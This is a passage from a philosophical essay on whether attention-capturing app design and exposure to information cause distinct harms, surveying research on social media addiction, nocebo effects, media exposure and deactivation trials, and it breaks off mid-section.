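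A user's goals are harder to identify than a driver's. A driver types in a destination, but someone who opens a video app in the evening may only want amusement. If the app amuses them until three in the morning, the company can say it gave them what they wanted. Williams would answer, following Frankfurt, that people also have wants about their wants. The user wants another video but wishes they didn't. Those desires conflict, although the wish to stop isn't always the wiser one. People who stay late at a party often regret it the next morning, even though some of them were right to stay.

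Johnson's *Attending Well in the Attention Economy* suggests a standard that doesn't depend on what users say they want. On this account, attention has a function, as the heart does, and that function is to organise a person's mental resources in ways that meet their needs in context. If so, a feed that holds the attention of someone who needs sleep makes their attention work badly, whether or not they regret it. This fits well with the needs-based account of harm. But the attention of someone reading a thriller at three in the morning works just as badly, so the standard doesn't show that attention-capturing design is special.

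One difference remains between the thriller and the feed. The thriller has the same chapters for everyone, and it ends.

### Castro and Pham on noxious markets

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, are more interested in the market than in the individual user. They describe two kinds of transaction. Users give companies their attention in return for a service, such as a news feed, and the companies auction that attention to advertisers. To judge this market, Castro and Pham borrow a framework from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious if it is toxic to important human values. Their argument is roughly this:

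1. A market can be noxious because it does extreme harm to individuals or to society, because its participants choose with weakened agency, or because it exploits their vulnerability.
2. The attention market scores highly on all four counts.
3. So the attention market is noxious, which is a reason to regulate it.

Satz thinks a high enough score on one criterion can be sufficient, so Castro and Pham's conclusion about the market could be right even if part of their argument fails.

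For harm to individuals, Castro and Pham rely mostly on surveys from before 2020 that link heavy use of social media to depression, loneliness and suicide risk, though they accept that older people may benefit from it. Even if experiments support the link, a survey of how long teenagers spend on Instagram can't separate the effects of endless scrolling from the effects of seeing other people's holidays. The harms to society depend even more on content, since watching harmless videos doesn't make people terrorists. Castro and Pham blame niche online channels for polarisation and extremism, and mention the gunman, a regular on the forum 8chan, who murdered some fifty people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019.

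The part about agency is more promising, because it doesn't depend on content. Castro and Pham draw on *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's 2014 design guide, which explains how to build a habit in four steps. First, a notification catches the user's attention. The user then does something simple, such as opening a photo, in the hope of a reward. The reward varies: sometimes the user finds dozens of likes, and sometimes nothing of much interest. Slot machines use the same unpredictability to keep people playing. Finally, the user contributes something, such as a photo of their own, which makes them more likely to come back. Sean Parker, one of Facebook's early executives, said in 2017 that its makers had knowingly been "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

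In Satz's framework, though, weakened agency is a separate complaint from harm, so this part of the argument is mainly about a wrong. It shows a harm only if using the apps leaves people less able to choose later, which Williams claimed in step four.

### The liberal defence of attention markets

A defender of these markets can say that adults know the apps take up their time and think the service is worth it. Billions of people get messaging and entertainment for free, including many who couldn't afford a subscription. People value their evenings differently, and a liberal state shouldn't tell them that an hour of dog videos is worth less than an hour of Proust. If an app treats its users badly, they can move to a better one, so competition should serve their interests without state intervention.

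Castro and Pham reply that an efficient market can still be a bad one. Economists call a situation Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, which can be true even when some people are destitute. A market in votes might also be Pareto-optimal, but we shouldn't tolerate one because it would damage democracy.

Competition also seems unlikely to work well here. In most markets, a seller who charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. Users of a free app give it their attention instead of money, and a rival that took less of their attention would have less to sell to advertisers. Williams observes that designs succeed in this economy by capturing as much attention as possible. So competition may give users more entertaining videos, but it also gives every company a reason to make stopping harder. Some people do pay for calmer services, and a defender could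 fairly ask why more don't, though this is partly because their friends use the free ones.

The claim that users choose the trade faces a similar difficulty. According to figures that Castro and Pham cite, 97 per cent of American pupils in their last year of school used social media in 2015. One teenager told the psychologist Jean Twenge that people who stayed off it might miss out on plans. Many adults need these platforms for work, particularly in Asia, where businesses often prefer messaging apps to email. These examples show a need to exchange messages rather than a need for an endless feed. If the same app contains both, people have to accept the feed to get the messages, so their use of the app is weak evidence that they wanted the feed.

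### Addiction as a moral charge

Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez, who teach business ethics at Santa Clara University, argued in 2021 that companies wrong users by addicting them to social media. Their case has several parts:

1. Social media companies design their platforms in ways that addict some users.
2. Addiction damages capabilities that people need for a life of dignity.
3. The platforms could provide most of their benefits without the addictive features.
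4. Companies use people's own data to addict them, which treats their interests as if they didn't matter.
5. Companies profit from users' cravings and from the fact that hardly anyone can avoid the internet.
6. So addicting users harms them without justification, and also demeans and exploits them.

Bhargava and Velasquez adopt the psychologist Mark Griffiths's description of addiction. An addictive activity dominates a person's thoughts and changes their mood. The person needs more and more of it to get the same effect, feels distress when they can't have it, and finds that it conflicts with the rest of their life. When they try to stop, they relapse. The American Psychiatric Association has recognised gambling as an addiction since 2013, but had not officially classified excessive internet use as one when Bhargava and Velasquez wrote. Estimates of how many people are addicted to social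 media run from 8.6 per cent in a Peruvian study to 36.9 per cent of users in an Indian one. Bhargava and Velasquez admit that it is hard to say how common the problem is, because the studies used such different questionnaires.

Bhargava and Velasquez base their account of the damage on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that human dignity requires. They think addiction to social media impairs seven of them, including bodily health, friendship and play. They also say that many of these harms arise because hours spent on the app are not available for anything else. Most of the harms they list are therefore familiar ones that result from lost time. The clearest exception is harm to practical reason, the capability to form a view of what is good and plan one's life by it. Someone who keeps deciding to stop using the app and keeps failing loses some of that capability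 as well as time.

Their third premise is a good answer to the claim that the benefits of social media outweigh the harms. A surgeon can't remove an appendix without cutting the patient open, but friends could exchange photos on Snapchat without "streaks", the count of consecutive days on which two users have sent each other pictures. The premise also suggests that when we ask whether a feed harmed Mia, the user who would have slept more without it, the fair comparison may be the same service without the features that prolong use. A company could reply that those features bring in the advertising money that keeps the service free. If so, removing them might mean charging for the service, and some people would lose access.

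The claim that companies demean their users starts from a difference between apps and cigarettes. Unlike a cigarette, a ranking system adjusts to each person, using what they watch to change their feed, so users help to make the app harder for themselves to leave. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a café that secretly makes your coffee more addictive every time you buy one. They think this is more insulting than paternalism, because a paternalist is at least trying to do what is best for you.

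The café's conduct is insulting, but the insult seems to depend on the addiction. A bookseller who remembers what you like and uses that to sell you another novel doesn't demean you. For users who aren't addicted, a feed that adapts to their tastes may be more like the bookseller than the café.

Bhargava and Velasquez take their account of exploitation from the philosopher Allen Wood, who holds that exploiting someone means using their weakness for your own ends. This is sometimes fine, as when a basketball player exploits a defender's lapse in attention, but it becomes wrong when it also shows disrespect. One weakness of social media users is their cravings, and another is that they can't avoid what triggers them. Someone who has given up social media still needs a phone, whereas a former gambler can stay out of casinos.

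Bhargava and Velasquez think the advertising business model gives companies a strong incentive to addict people, though they don't accuse anyone of setting out to do so. A company that depends on advertising needs people to keep looking. By contrast, a cigarette company makes the same money from a pack that the customer throws away, and Netflix gets the same subscription from people who never watch.

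If this is right, it is a serious charge against the companies. But demeaning or exploiting people wrongs them without adding to the harm. Only the damage to practical reason supports the claim that attention-capturing design does a distinct kind of harm, and it supports that claim only for people who are addicted.

### Between compulsion and choice

Addiction matters to this argument because it seems to take away the user's choice. If scrolling is compulsive, saying that the user could have put the phone down is no defence. But most people who scroll late at night are probably neither compelled nor entirely in control.

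White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, resists what he calls the "control argument", that automated systems influence people in ways they have little or no control over. He has also criticised Williams, and Bhargava and Velasquez, for relying on an outdated psychology of attention, self-control or addiction. Psychologists used to classify attention as either voluntary, as when someone looks for their keys, or involuntary, as when a loud bang makes them turn round. Neither category fits a person whose eye goes straight to a familiar app icon because opening the app has been rewarding before, since nothing startled them and they hadn't decided to look.

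White also sees choice in habits. Someone may pick up their phone at dinner almost automatically, but the habit grew out of many earlier choices, each made for some reason. He concludes that choice is always present to some degree. He doesn't infer that users are to blame for their habits, since people can be responsible for something without deserving blame.

A habit doesn't prove that users are helpless, but companies can't treat every tap as proof that a user freely chose to continue. The argument can also cover users who aren't addicted. Someone who stays up until three looking at recipes may meet none of Griffiths's criteria for addiction, but the design may still have made stopping somewhat harder. That is a milder charge than addiction, and it probably applies to many more people.

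People get better at ignoring a recurring distraction, such as a ticking clock. White also suggests that a feed may prevent this by always showing something new. If so, the design could weaken users' control over their attention even if every video were harmless, and experiments could test this.

### Browne and Watzl on what users trade

In *The attention market* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2026), Browne and Watzl think that people in attention markets trade "attentional landscaping potential", the power to influence what someone attends to by arranging what they see and hear. Similarly, a park designer can't force visitors to walk to the pond, but can lay the path so that most of them do. Attention itself can't be traded as bread is, because a company can't take a person's attention and use it as its own.

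The market has two sides. Users let a company arrange what appears on their screens in return for a service, and advertisers pay the company for some of that power, for example by buying a place on the screen where a certain sort of person is likely to look. Users usually pay no money, and most of the company's revenue comes from advertisers. Some competition lawyers prefer to call the company a distributor, which acquires attention from users and resells it to advertisers. The distinction may matter for antitrust law, but it makes little difference to the user.

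Browne and Watzl compare this, with some reservations, to the labour market, where people also sell a kind of influence over themselves. An employee gives an employer some say over how they spend the day. But employees usually know their hours and wages and have a rough idea of the work. Users of a feed have agreed to something much vaguer, and the argument against the market depends on this:

1. Users give a company the power to influence their attention.
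2. They can't foresee how the company will use that power or what effect it will have on them.
3. People can't put a sensible price on something whose effects they can't foresee.
4. So the fact that users accept the trade does little to show that it is a fair one or good for them.

Suppose Mia signs up in January to watch cooking videos. By June the ranking system has detected that she watches longest after midnight and that videos of kitchen disasters keep her watching. Nobody could have told her this when she signed up, because it depends on what she did afterwards. She couldn't have read a review of her feed either. Reviewers can warn people about a dull novel because everyone gets the same novel, but as Castro and Pham point out, two people who watch the same YouTube video will get different suggestions afterwards.

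A defender of the market can reply that people learn from experience. After six months of late nights, Mia has a fair idea of what the app does to her evenings, and she still uses it. This is a strong reply about tiredness, but a weaker one about changes in how long she can concentrate or what she cares about, because she can't easily tell what she would have been like without the app.

Even if Browne and Watzl are right, a company could use its power over Mia's attention to show her things that improve her life. Their argument undermines a defence of the market, that users wouldn't accept the trade if it were bad for them, but it doesn't show that the trade is bad for them.

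Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, challenges the liberal defence on different grounds. He points out that attention markets arose within an existing legal system, though people often describe them as the inevitable result of technology and market forces. He surveys how the general laws that govern trade, including property law, have treated the exchange of attention. If he is right, nobody can defend the present terms of trade as what people agreed on before the state got involved. But dependence on law doesn't show that the terms are bad, since bookshops depend on property law too.

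### Whether regulation would be paternalist

Even people who accept some of these arguments may worry that regulating feeds would be paternalist, interfering with adults' choices for their own good. Castro and Pham try to avoid this by proposing measures that help people choose for themselves, modeled on early tobacco regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, Congress required warning labels on cigarettes but didn't ban them. Castro and Pham suggest that apps could carry an unskippable warning about excessive screen time, or that the industry could set up a board to rate apps, as video game makers did in 1994.

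But the history of tobacco doesn't show that labels are enough. The review that Castro and Pham quote lists higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free policies among the measures that did most to reduce smoking, all of which go well beyond informing people.

Bhargava and Velasquez suggest making social media easier to leave. At the time they wrote, someone who wanted to deactivate a Facebook account had to find the right entry in a menu of thirteen and then another in a menu of five. Facebook then showed them photographs of friends who would miss them, asked them to pick one of ten reasons for leaving, and asked whether they were sure. Logging in again, even by accident, reactivated the account. A law that required a simpler procedure would hardly be paternalist, because it would only help people act on a decision they had already made. A rule that autoplay must be off until the user turns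 it on would hardly be more paternalist, since anyone who likes autoplay could still have it.

Others accept the charge of paternalism. Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, defends coercive paternalism as better than relying on nudges or on "social antibodies", the customs that people develop to protect themselves against new temptations. Such coercion is easiest to defend for children, whom Mill excluded from his harm principle, and much harder to defend for adults who know what the feed does and would still rather stay up using it.

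If Williams is right, the objection loses some of its force even for adults. The usual reason for leaving people's choices alone is respect for their ability to run their own lives, which is also a reason to protect that ability from damage. But this argument depends on showing that feeds do damage it, and a regulator who merely disapproved of what people watch could make the same claim.

### A new kind of harm or a new means

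If attention-capturing design does weaken people's ability to direct their attention and live by their own values, that harm meets both conditions and is therefore distinct from the harms that content does. It doesn't depend on what the videos show, and it is more than lost time because it affects what people can do after they put the phone down.

That doesn't make it a new kind of harm. For centuries, alcohol and gambling have ruined people's ability to run their lives. According to Bhargava and Velasquez, some of the design techniques that apps use were first developed to keep gamblers at computerised slot machines. Apps are newer in that they adjust to each user, and people carry them around all day on devices they also need for work. These features make the harm easier to inflict on a great many people, but they don't change what kind of harm it is.

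Existing accounts of harm can also cover attention-capturing design. On the needs-based account, a lasting loss of control over one's attention would count as damage to a capacity, and on the wider view it is a harm if it makes someone's life go worse. Mia's critics can therefore make their case without a new concept of harm.

Attention-capturing design can still be worth treating separately from harmful content, because a regulator can restrict autoplay without judging any videos. To justify the restriction on Williams's grounds, the regulator would need evidence that autoplay itself, rather than the appeal of the videos, weakens people's control, and that the effect lasts beyond a single evening. For someone who stays up watching until 3 a.m. once a month, the harm is probably just a bad night's sleep. Someone who has spent a year trying to stop and can't may be right to complain of lost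 control, even if they enjoyed every video.

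## Does the listener's own mind break the link between message and injury?

A threatening letter does nothing to a person who can't read it, whereas a stone can break someone's nose regardless of what they think. People who doubt that exposure to information injures anyone often argue from this difference that the listener's own mind produces the injury, so the message didn't cause it, or at least the speaker isn't to blame. Whether they are right depends on what the mind has to do before a message takes effect.

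### Three routes from message to effect

Some effects occur only through the hearer's judgement. For example, an investor reads a false report that a company is about to fail, believes it and sells the shares at a loss. The investor could have checked the report or waited a day. Scanlon's early principle, which he later gave up, concerned such effects.

Other effects depend on what a message means but not on any decision by the recipient. Someone who reads that a stranger knows where their daughter goes to school has to understand the message to be frightened by it. But they don't decide to be frightened, and their heart starts racing before they can think it over.

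A few effects occur with hardly any understanding of the message. A siren makes people jump whatever language they speak. A phone that buzzes every ten minutes can keep someone awake even if they never read the notifications, and a jingle can get stuck in the head of someone who dislikes the product.

The boundary between the two cases is blurred, because the parent must believe the threat to be injured by it, just as the investor must believe the report, and neither can choose what to believe. But unlike the parent, the investor still had a decision to make after believing the message.

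A listener's decision doesn't always break the link. Someone who drinks poisoned coffee chose to pick up the cup, but the poisoner still killed them, because the victim didn't know about the poison. The same goes for the doctor whose lie leads a patient to sell their house. So only a free and informed decision could break the link. Experiments can test whether messages also affect people who make no decision.

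### Warnings that produce symptoms

The best-studied example is the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. *Optimized communication during risk disclosure to reduce nocebo headache after lumbar puncture* reports that 76 per cent of the general side effects people reported in large COVID-19 vaccine trials were not caused by the vaccine. Headaches also became more common after news reports about vaccine side effects, so the warning need not come from a doctor.

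The 76 per cent figure overstates the effect of expectation, since some of those people would have had a headache that day anyway. To isolate the nocebo effect, researchers also need a group that gets no treatment. *Not so great expectations* describes an experiment that compares people who use a nasal spray containing only salt water with people who get no spray.

Researchers have also varied the warning itself, with mixed results. The 2026 review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes a study in which men treated for enlarged prostates were more likely to report a sexual side effect if they had heard that such effects were possible. But patients with back pain who heard a more alarming account of the risks of acupuncture did not report significantly more problems. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), researchers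 told some people that a cream had a 25 per cent chance of making them itch and told others 60 per cent. Neither group reported more itching than a control group.

It is also hard to tell whether a warning creates a symptom or only changes what people blame for it. In another experiment in the 2026 review, about a quarter of participants attributed symptoms to a medicine that didn't exist. The review concludes that nocebo side effects appear mainly in what patients report, and much less in measurable physical worsening. Attempts to prevent nocebo effects face the same problem. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes an experiment in which people who had learned about the nocebo effect took an inert tablet. They attributed fewer symptoms to it after two minutes, but not after four days, and even the early result may mean only that they blamed the tablet less, not that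 they had fewer symptoms.

If a warning about a pill's side effects gives someone a new headache, the pain is real whether or not any instrument can detect it. On the wider view of harm, the headache is a small harm, but on the needs-based account it is a harm only if it stops the person doing something. The warning has not injured someone who merely blames an old headache on the pill.

### Genetic results handed out at random

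There is stronger evidence that information can change the body. In *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested people for genes related to obesity and then told them, at random, that they had either a high-risk or a protective version. In one experiment, 116 people exercised, and the result they were given changed how their heart and lungs responded, how hard the exercise felt and how long they kept running. In another, 107 people ate, and the result they were given changed both how full they felt and their physiological signs of fullness. In some cases, the result people were given had a larger effect than their actual genes.

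Because the researchers assigned the results at random, less healthy people were not more likely to get bad news. The endurance finding is the weaker evidence, since a runner who expects to do badly may decide to stop early. Deciding to change one's physiological response to a meal seems much harder. Still, some of the difference may come from good news helping one group rather than bad news hurting the other, and a change during one session does not establish lasting damage.

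A newer experiment found effects on feelings but not on the body. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses to acute stress*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) took cheek swabs from 76 healthy young adults and gave them invented results. One group heard that they were genetically very susceptible to stress, another that they were not, and a third that they were not but had a high risk of diabetes. Everyone then did a mock job interview in front of two expressionless assessors and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17.

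Afterwards, the people who believed they were susceptible to stress rated their concern about the result at 2.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.4 in the low-risk group and 1.9 in the diabetes group. Just after hearing the news, they had also felt more restless than the low-risk group by about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But their heart rate, blood pressure and levels of the stress hormone cortisol responded to the interview much as everyone else's did.

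This means that the effect on the body is less well established than the effect on how people feel. It doesn't refute Turnwald and colleagues, who studied different genes and different bodily responses. Vogel and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a small effect. They also suggest that people already have firm views about how they cope with stress, which one sheet of paper may not change.

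Both experiments used deception, whereas the patient in the diagnosis case hears the truth. Vogel and colleagues mention a study of people who carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Those who knew they carried it did worse on memory tests than those who didn't know, so accurate information may impair people too.

Most people seem to cope with milder news. *Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition* reports on more than 1,900 employees of health and technology companies who bought a genetic test at a discount. About six months after receiving their results, they were no more anxious than before. The employees wanted to know their risk, and a somewhat raised risk is much less frightening than a diagnosis, so the finding is only mildly reassuring about patients in general.

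Telling people their genetic risks also does little to change what they choose to do. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pools six studies with 1,704 participants and finds no effect on how much they exercised. A test result may change how someone's body responds to exercise without persuading them to exercise more.

### Watching terrible things

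*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 American adults, taken two to four weeks after the bombings of April 2013. People who had spent six or more hours a day following the bombings in the media during the first week scored about 16 points higher on a scale of acute stress symptoms than people who had spent less than an hour and a half a day. The average score for the whole sample was 43. People directly exposed to the bombings scored only about 6 points higher than people who were not. Those who had followed the most coverage were also nine times as likely to have high acute stress, though only 4.5 per cent of the whole sample did.

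The comparison with direct exposure is less surprising than it sounds. Most of the people the researchers counted as directly exposed were not at the race but had someone close to them there. Only about 1 per cent of the sample, roughly fifty people, had been at or near the site. *It matters what you see*, a later article by the same team, presents heavy viewing as a stronger predictor of stress than being present at the bombings, but that is hard to establish from so few people.

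A more serious doubt is whether the coverage caused the stress, because frightened people may watch more news. Holman and colleagues had unusually good data for testing this. For most respondents, they had information from before the bombings about diagnosed mental illness and usual television viewing, and neither explained the link. But people with no history of illness might still have kept the television on because this attack frightened them. Silver told The Conversation that the study's conclusions were not causal. *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder* reports a similar link in China early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but leaves the same question open.

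Holman and colleagues cite laboratory research in which watching a traumatic film produced flashbacks. The experimenters chose what people watched, so distress can't have led them to the film. It is therefore reasonable to think that the bombing coverage caused some of the stress, but probably less than the 16 points suggest.

Most people in the survey coped well, and Holman and colleagues call the population's resilience "tremendous". We can't tell from a single survey how many of the rest recovered. Holman and colleagues also cite research in which early exposure to coverage of the 11 September 2001 attacks predicted increases in symptoms over the next three years, so we shouldn't assume that distress always fades.

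Content moderators watch disturbing material for a living, so they can't just switch it off as viewers of the news can. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* explains that they often have 10 to 30 seconds to judge a post and sometimes judge thousands in a shift. Much of the material is spam, but some of it shows extreme violence or sexual abuse. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including unwanted memories of what they saw. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a clinical case of full post-traumatic stress disorder.

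These moderators know what the video shows and that they are in no danger, and nobody has deceived them or persuaded them of anything, yet the memories still return. A case report can't show how often this happens, and we can't use moderators' own accounts to separate the effect of the images from the strain of making thousands of hurried decisions. But police officers and social workers, who are also exposed to other people's suffering, have similar problems, so the images are more likely to be partly responsible.

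### What trigger warnings can and can't do

If people could use their own minds to protect themselves from upsetting material, a warning ought to help by giving them time to prepare. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland and colleagues pooled the research and found that warnings did not change how people felt about the material once they saw it, but did make them more anxious beforehand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, nine studies support the first finding and five the second.

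Few people use warnings to avoid the material. In a week-long diary study of 261 young people, described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), almost 90 per cent of those who saw a warning looked anyway. Bridgland, who led the study, told The Independent that vulnerable groups did not avoid the material more than others. Wording may matter. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a study in which different wordings changed how people responded, though none reduced distress.

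The research suggests that people have more control over whether they look at upsetting material than over how they feel afterwards. It doesn't show that the material itself is harmless. Choosing to look may make people partly responsible for their distress, but it doesn't prevent that distress.

### News about suicide

Suicide is the gravest injury that researchers have linked to exposure, and unlike a nocebo headache, it involves an act by the reader. Researchers call a rise in suicides following media reports the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, explain that a rise is more likely when the coverage is prominent, concerns a celebrity or describes the method in detail.

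Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most point to a causal effect. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, also found that most of the 56 articles they reviewed linked media reporting to suicidal behaviour, but warned of reporting bias, which can arise when researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones. One of the largest studies, cited by Scotti Requena and colleagues, analysed 14,638 Austrian articles and linked high volumes of reporting to higher suicide rates, but national figures can't show whether the people who died had read any of the articles.

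If reports cause suicides, more careful reporting should prevent some. Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries that had issued guidelines for journalists. After the guidelines came out, news items were about a third more likely to leave out the method. Only three of the studies counted suicides. Their combined results showed a 3 per cent lower rate after the guidelines, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. That range is too wide to show whether the guidelines saved lives.

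Some stories seem to protect people. Accounts of someone coping with a suicidal crisis can reduce suicidal thinking, and a song by the rapper Logic, whose title was a helpline's phone number, substantially increased calls to the line. It is natural to say that the song helped people by giving them a reason to call, but anyone who thinks that a listener's decision always breaks the link would have to say that it helped nobody. A report can likewise contribute to a death even though the reader acted on it, particularly if the reader was in a crisis and unable to make a settled decision.

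### The Facebook experiment

Unlike the research above, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) studied ordinary posts in a feed. For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed which of their friends' posts 689,003 Facebook users saw. For some users, they hid some of the posts that contained positive words, and for others, some of those that contained negative words. They then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

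Users who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations. The share of positive words fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so this amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people.

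The experiment is good evidence that other people's posts affect what users write. It is weaker evidence about mood, since someone may write less cheerfully to fit in with gloomy friends while feeling about the same as usual. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), an observational study, provides similar evidence. It found that rain changes the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it isn't raining.

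An effect this small does not injure the average user, though the change could have affected a few users badly. The effect might still matter when added up across hundreds of millions of users. But it is weak evidence that an ordinary feed seriously harms people by spreading bad moods. Critics of late-night scrolling have a better case if they limit their argument to lost sleep.

Much of the controversy was about consent. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as agreement to take part. The journal's editor, Inder Verma, accepted in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that the federal rules on research did not bind a private company, but he worried that users had not given proper informed consent or had a chance to opt out. Someone who believes in a right to mental integrity could make that complaint even if no user felt any worse.

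### From injury to blame

The genetic experiments show that exposure can affect the body without contact, and the moderators' symptoms make it hard to maintain that exposure never injures. McLeod and colleagues can accept both results because they deny only that offence is harm. None of the research above tested offence. A man who runs less well after bad genetic news has not judged the news indecent or unjust, and his moral views presumably made no difference to his response. To show that offence injures people, researchers would need evidence that disgust or outrage itself leaves them ill or unable to function.

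Causing an injury by speaking doesn't necessarily make the speaker responsible for it. A doctor may give a patient a headache by listing a drug's side effects, but as *Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects* points out, patients can't give informed consent without such warnings. Suppose instead that a colleague falsely tells you, as a joke, that the milk in your tea was sour, and you feel sick all afternoon. The doctor and the colleague caused similar symptoms in a similar way, but only the colleague wronged anyone.

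They differ in what each owed the listener and whether each had a good reason to speak. The doctor might still deserve criticism for describing the risks in a needlessly frightening way. Similarly, a newspaper can report a celebrity's suicide without describing the method, and editors know why they are asked to leave it out.

The former partner who sends months of threats can hardly blame the recipient's mind for a fear he set out to produce.

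## Can the effects of design be measured apart from those of content?

To show that attention-capturing design does a distinct kind of harm, critics need evidence that it damages people even when every video is harmless. Most research on social media can't provide this because it compares people who use an app with people who don't, and someone who gives up an app loses both its videos and its autoplay. A better experiment would change the design and keep the videos the same. Apparently nobody has run it in full, though several studies come close to parts of it.

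### Four versions of one app

Suppose researchers randomly assign several thousand people to use one of four versions of a video app for eight weeks. Two versions have autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. The other two stop after each video and send no notifications. Within each pair, one version offers the ordinary mix of videos, including diet tips and street fights, and the other offers only recipes and dogs. Statisticians call this a two-by-two trial. The invented figures below give each group's average well-being at the end, on the 0-to-100 scale used earlier for Mia and Leo.

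| | Harmless videos | Ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
| Plain design | 70 | 67 |
| Attention-capturing design | 66 | 58 |

The attention-capturing design lowers well-being by 4 points with harmless videos (70 − 66) and by 9 with the ordinary mix (67 − 58). The ordinary mix lowers it by 3 points in the plain app and by 8 in the attention-capturing one. If the two effects added up, people who got both would score 70 − 4 − 3 = 63. They score 58, and the 5-point difference is the interaction between design and content. Perhaps autoplay keeps people watching the street fights for longer.

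The argument made by Williams and other critics depends on the 4-point difference between the two groups with harmless videos. If both groups had scored 70 and the other figures had stayed the same, the design would still do damage, but only by making bad videos worse for people. Taking down those videos would then solve the problem.

Even the 4 points might reflect only lost sleep. To find out, the researchers would also have to test how well people can direct their attention, and repeat the test after everyone had spent a few weeks without the app and caught up on sleep. If the people who had used the attention-capturing versions still did worse, that would be evidence for Williams's claim.

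Ranking is harder to fit into the trial because it is a design feature that works by choosing content. The researchers could restrict the ranking system to the harmless videos, so that it might learn that Mia likes kitchen disasters but could never show her anything nasty. This would hold the kind of content fixed, but not the particular videos. Stricter control is probably impossible, since a ranking system is meant to choose different videos for different people.

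### Giving up a whole platform

The best-known experiments ask people to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied Americans who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These participants watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and families. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook much less than they had before it.

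A later and much larger trial took place before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about deactivation.

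Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

These small gains are hard to attribute to less attention-capturing design, because many people switched to other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. Some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also have endless feeds. The trial resembles Leo's case, in which the alternative to the feed was a rival app, so it could have missed a harm that all these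 apps cause. Since the Instagram users gained no time offline, their improvement, if it was real, probably didn't come from extra sleep or evenings with friends.

In 2025, Noah Castelo and colleagues published a trial that blocked the internet on people's phones for two weeks, which closed off most of these alternatives. Participants felt better and did better on a test of sustained attention. The attention result is especially relevant to Williams's argument, and a test is harder to influence than a questionnaire. But the block removed news, email and harmful videos along with the feeds, so the trial can't show which of them was responsible.

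Research on Facebook's early years suggests that a platform can harm users without most of the features that critics now blame. Because Facebook spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They concluded that its arrival worsened students' mental health. As Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so an endless ranked feed can't have been the cause. The students may have suffered from comparing themselves with their classmates, which would be an effect of content.

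All the deactivation trials also have people leave while most of their friends stay. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), describes work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on what this leaves out. Users say that social media benefits them, given that everyone else is on it. But the net effect is negative once one counts the harm to people who stay off and miss out. Many users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included. If so, a trial in which one student quits may show less benefit than the whole year group would get from quitting together. But people might want everyone to leave because of the scrolling, the content or the pressure to keep up, so this work doesn't isolate the effect of design either.

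### Where the figure of 31 per cent comes from

Another approach is to ask how much of their use people would rather avoid. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment tested two treatments, a payment and a tool for setting limits.

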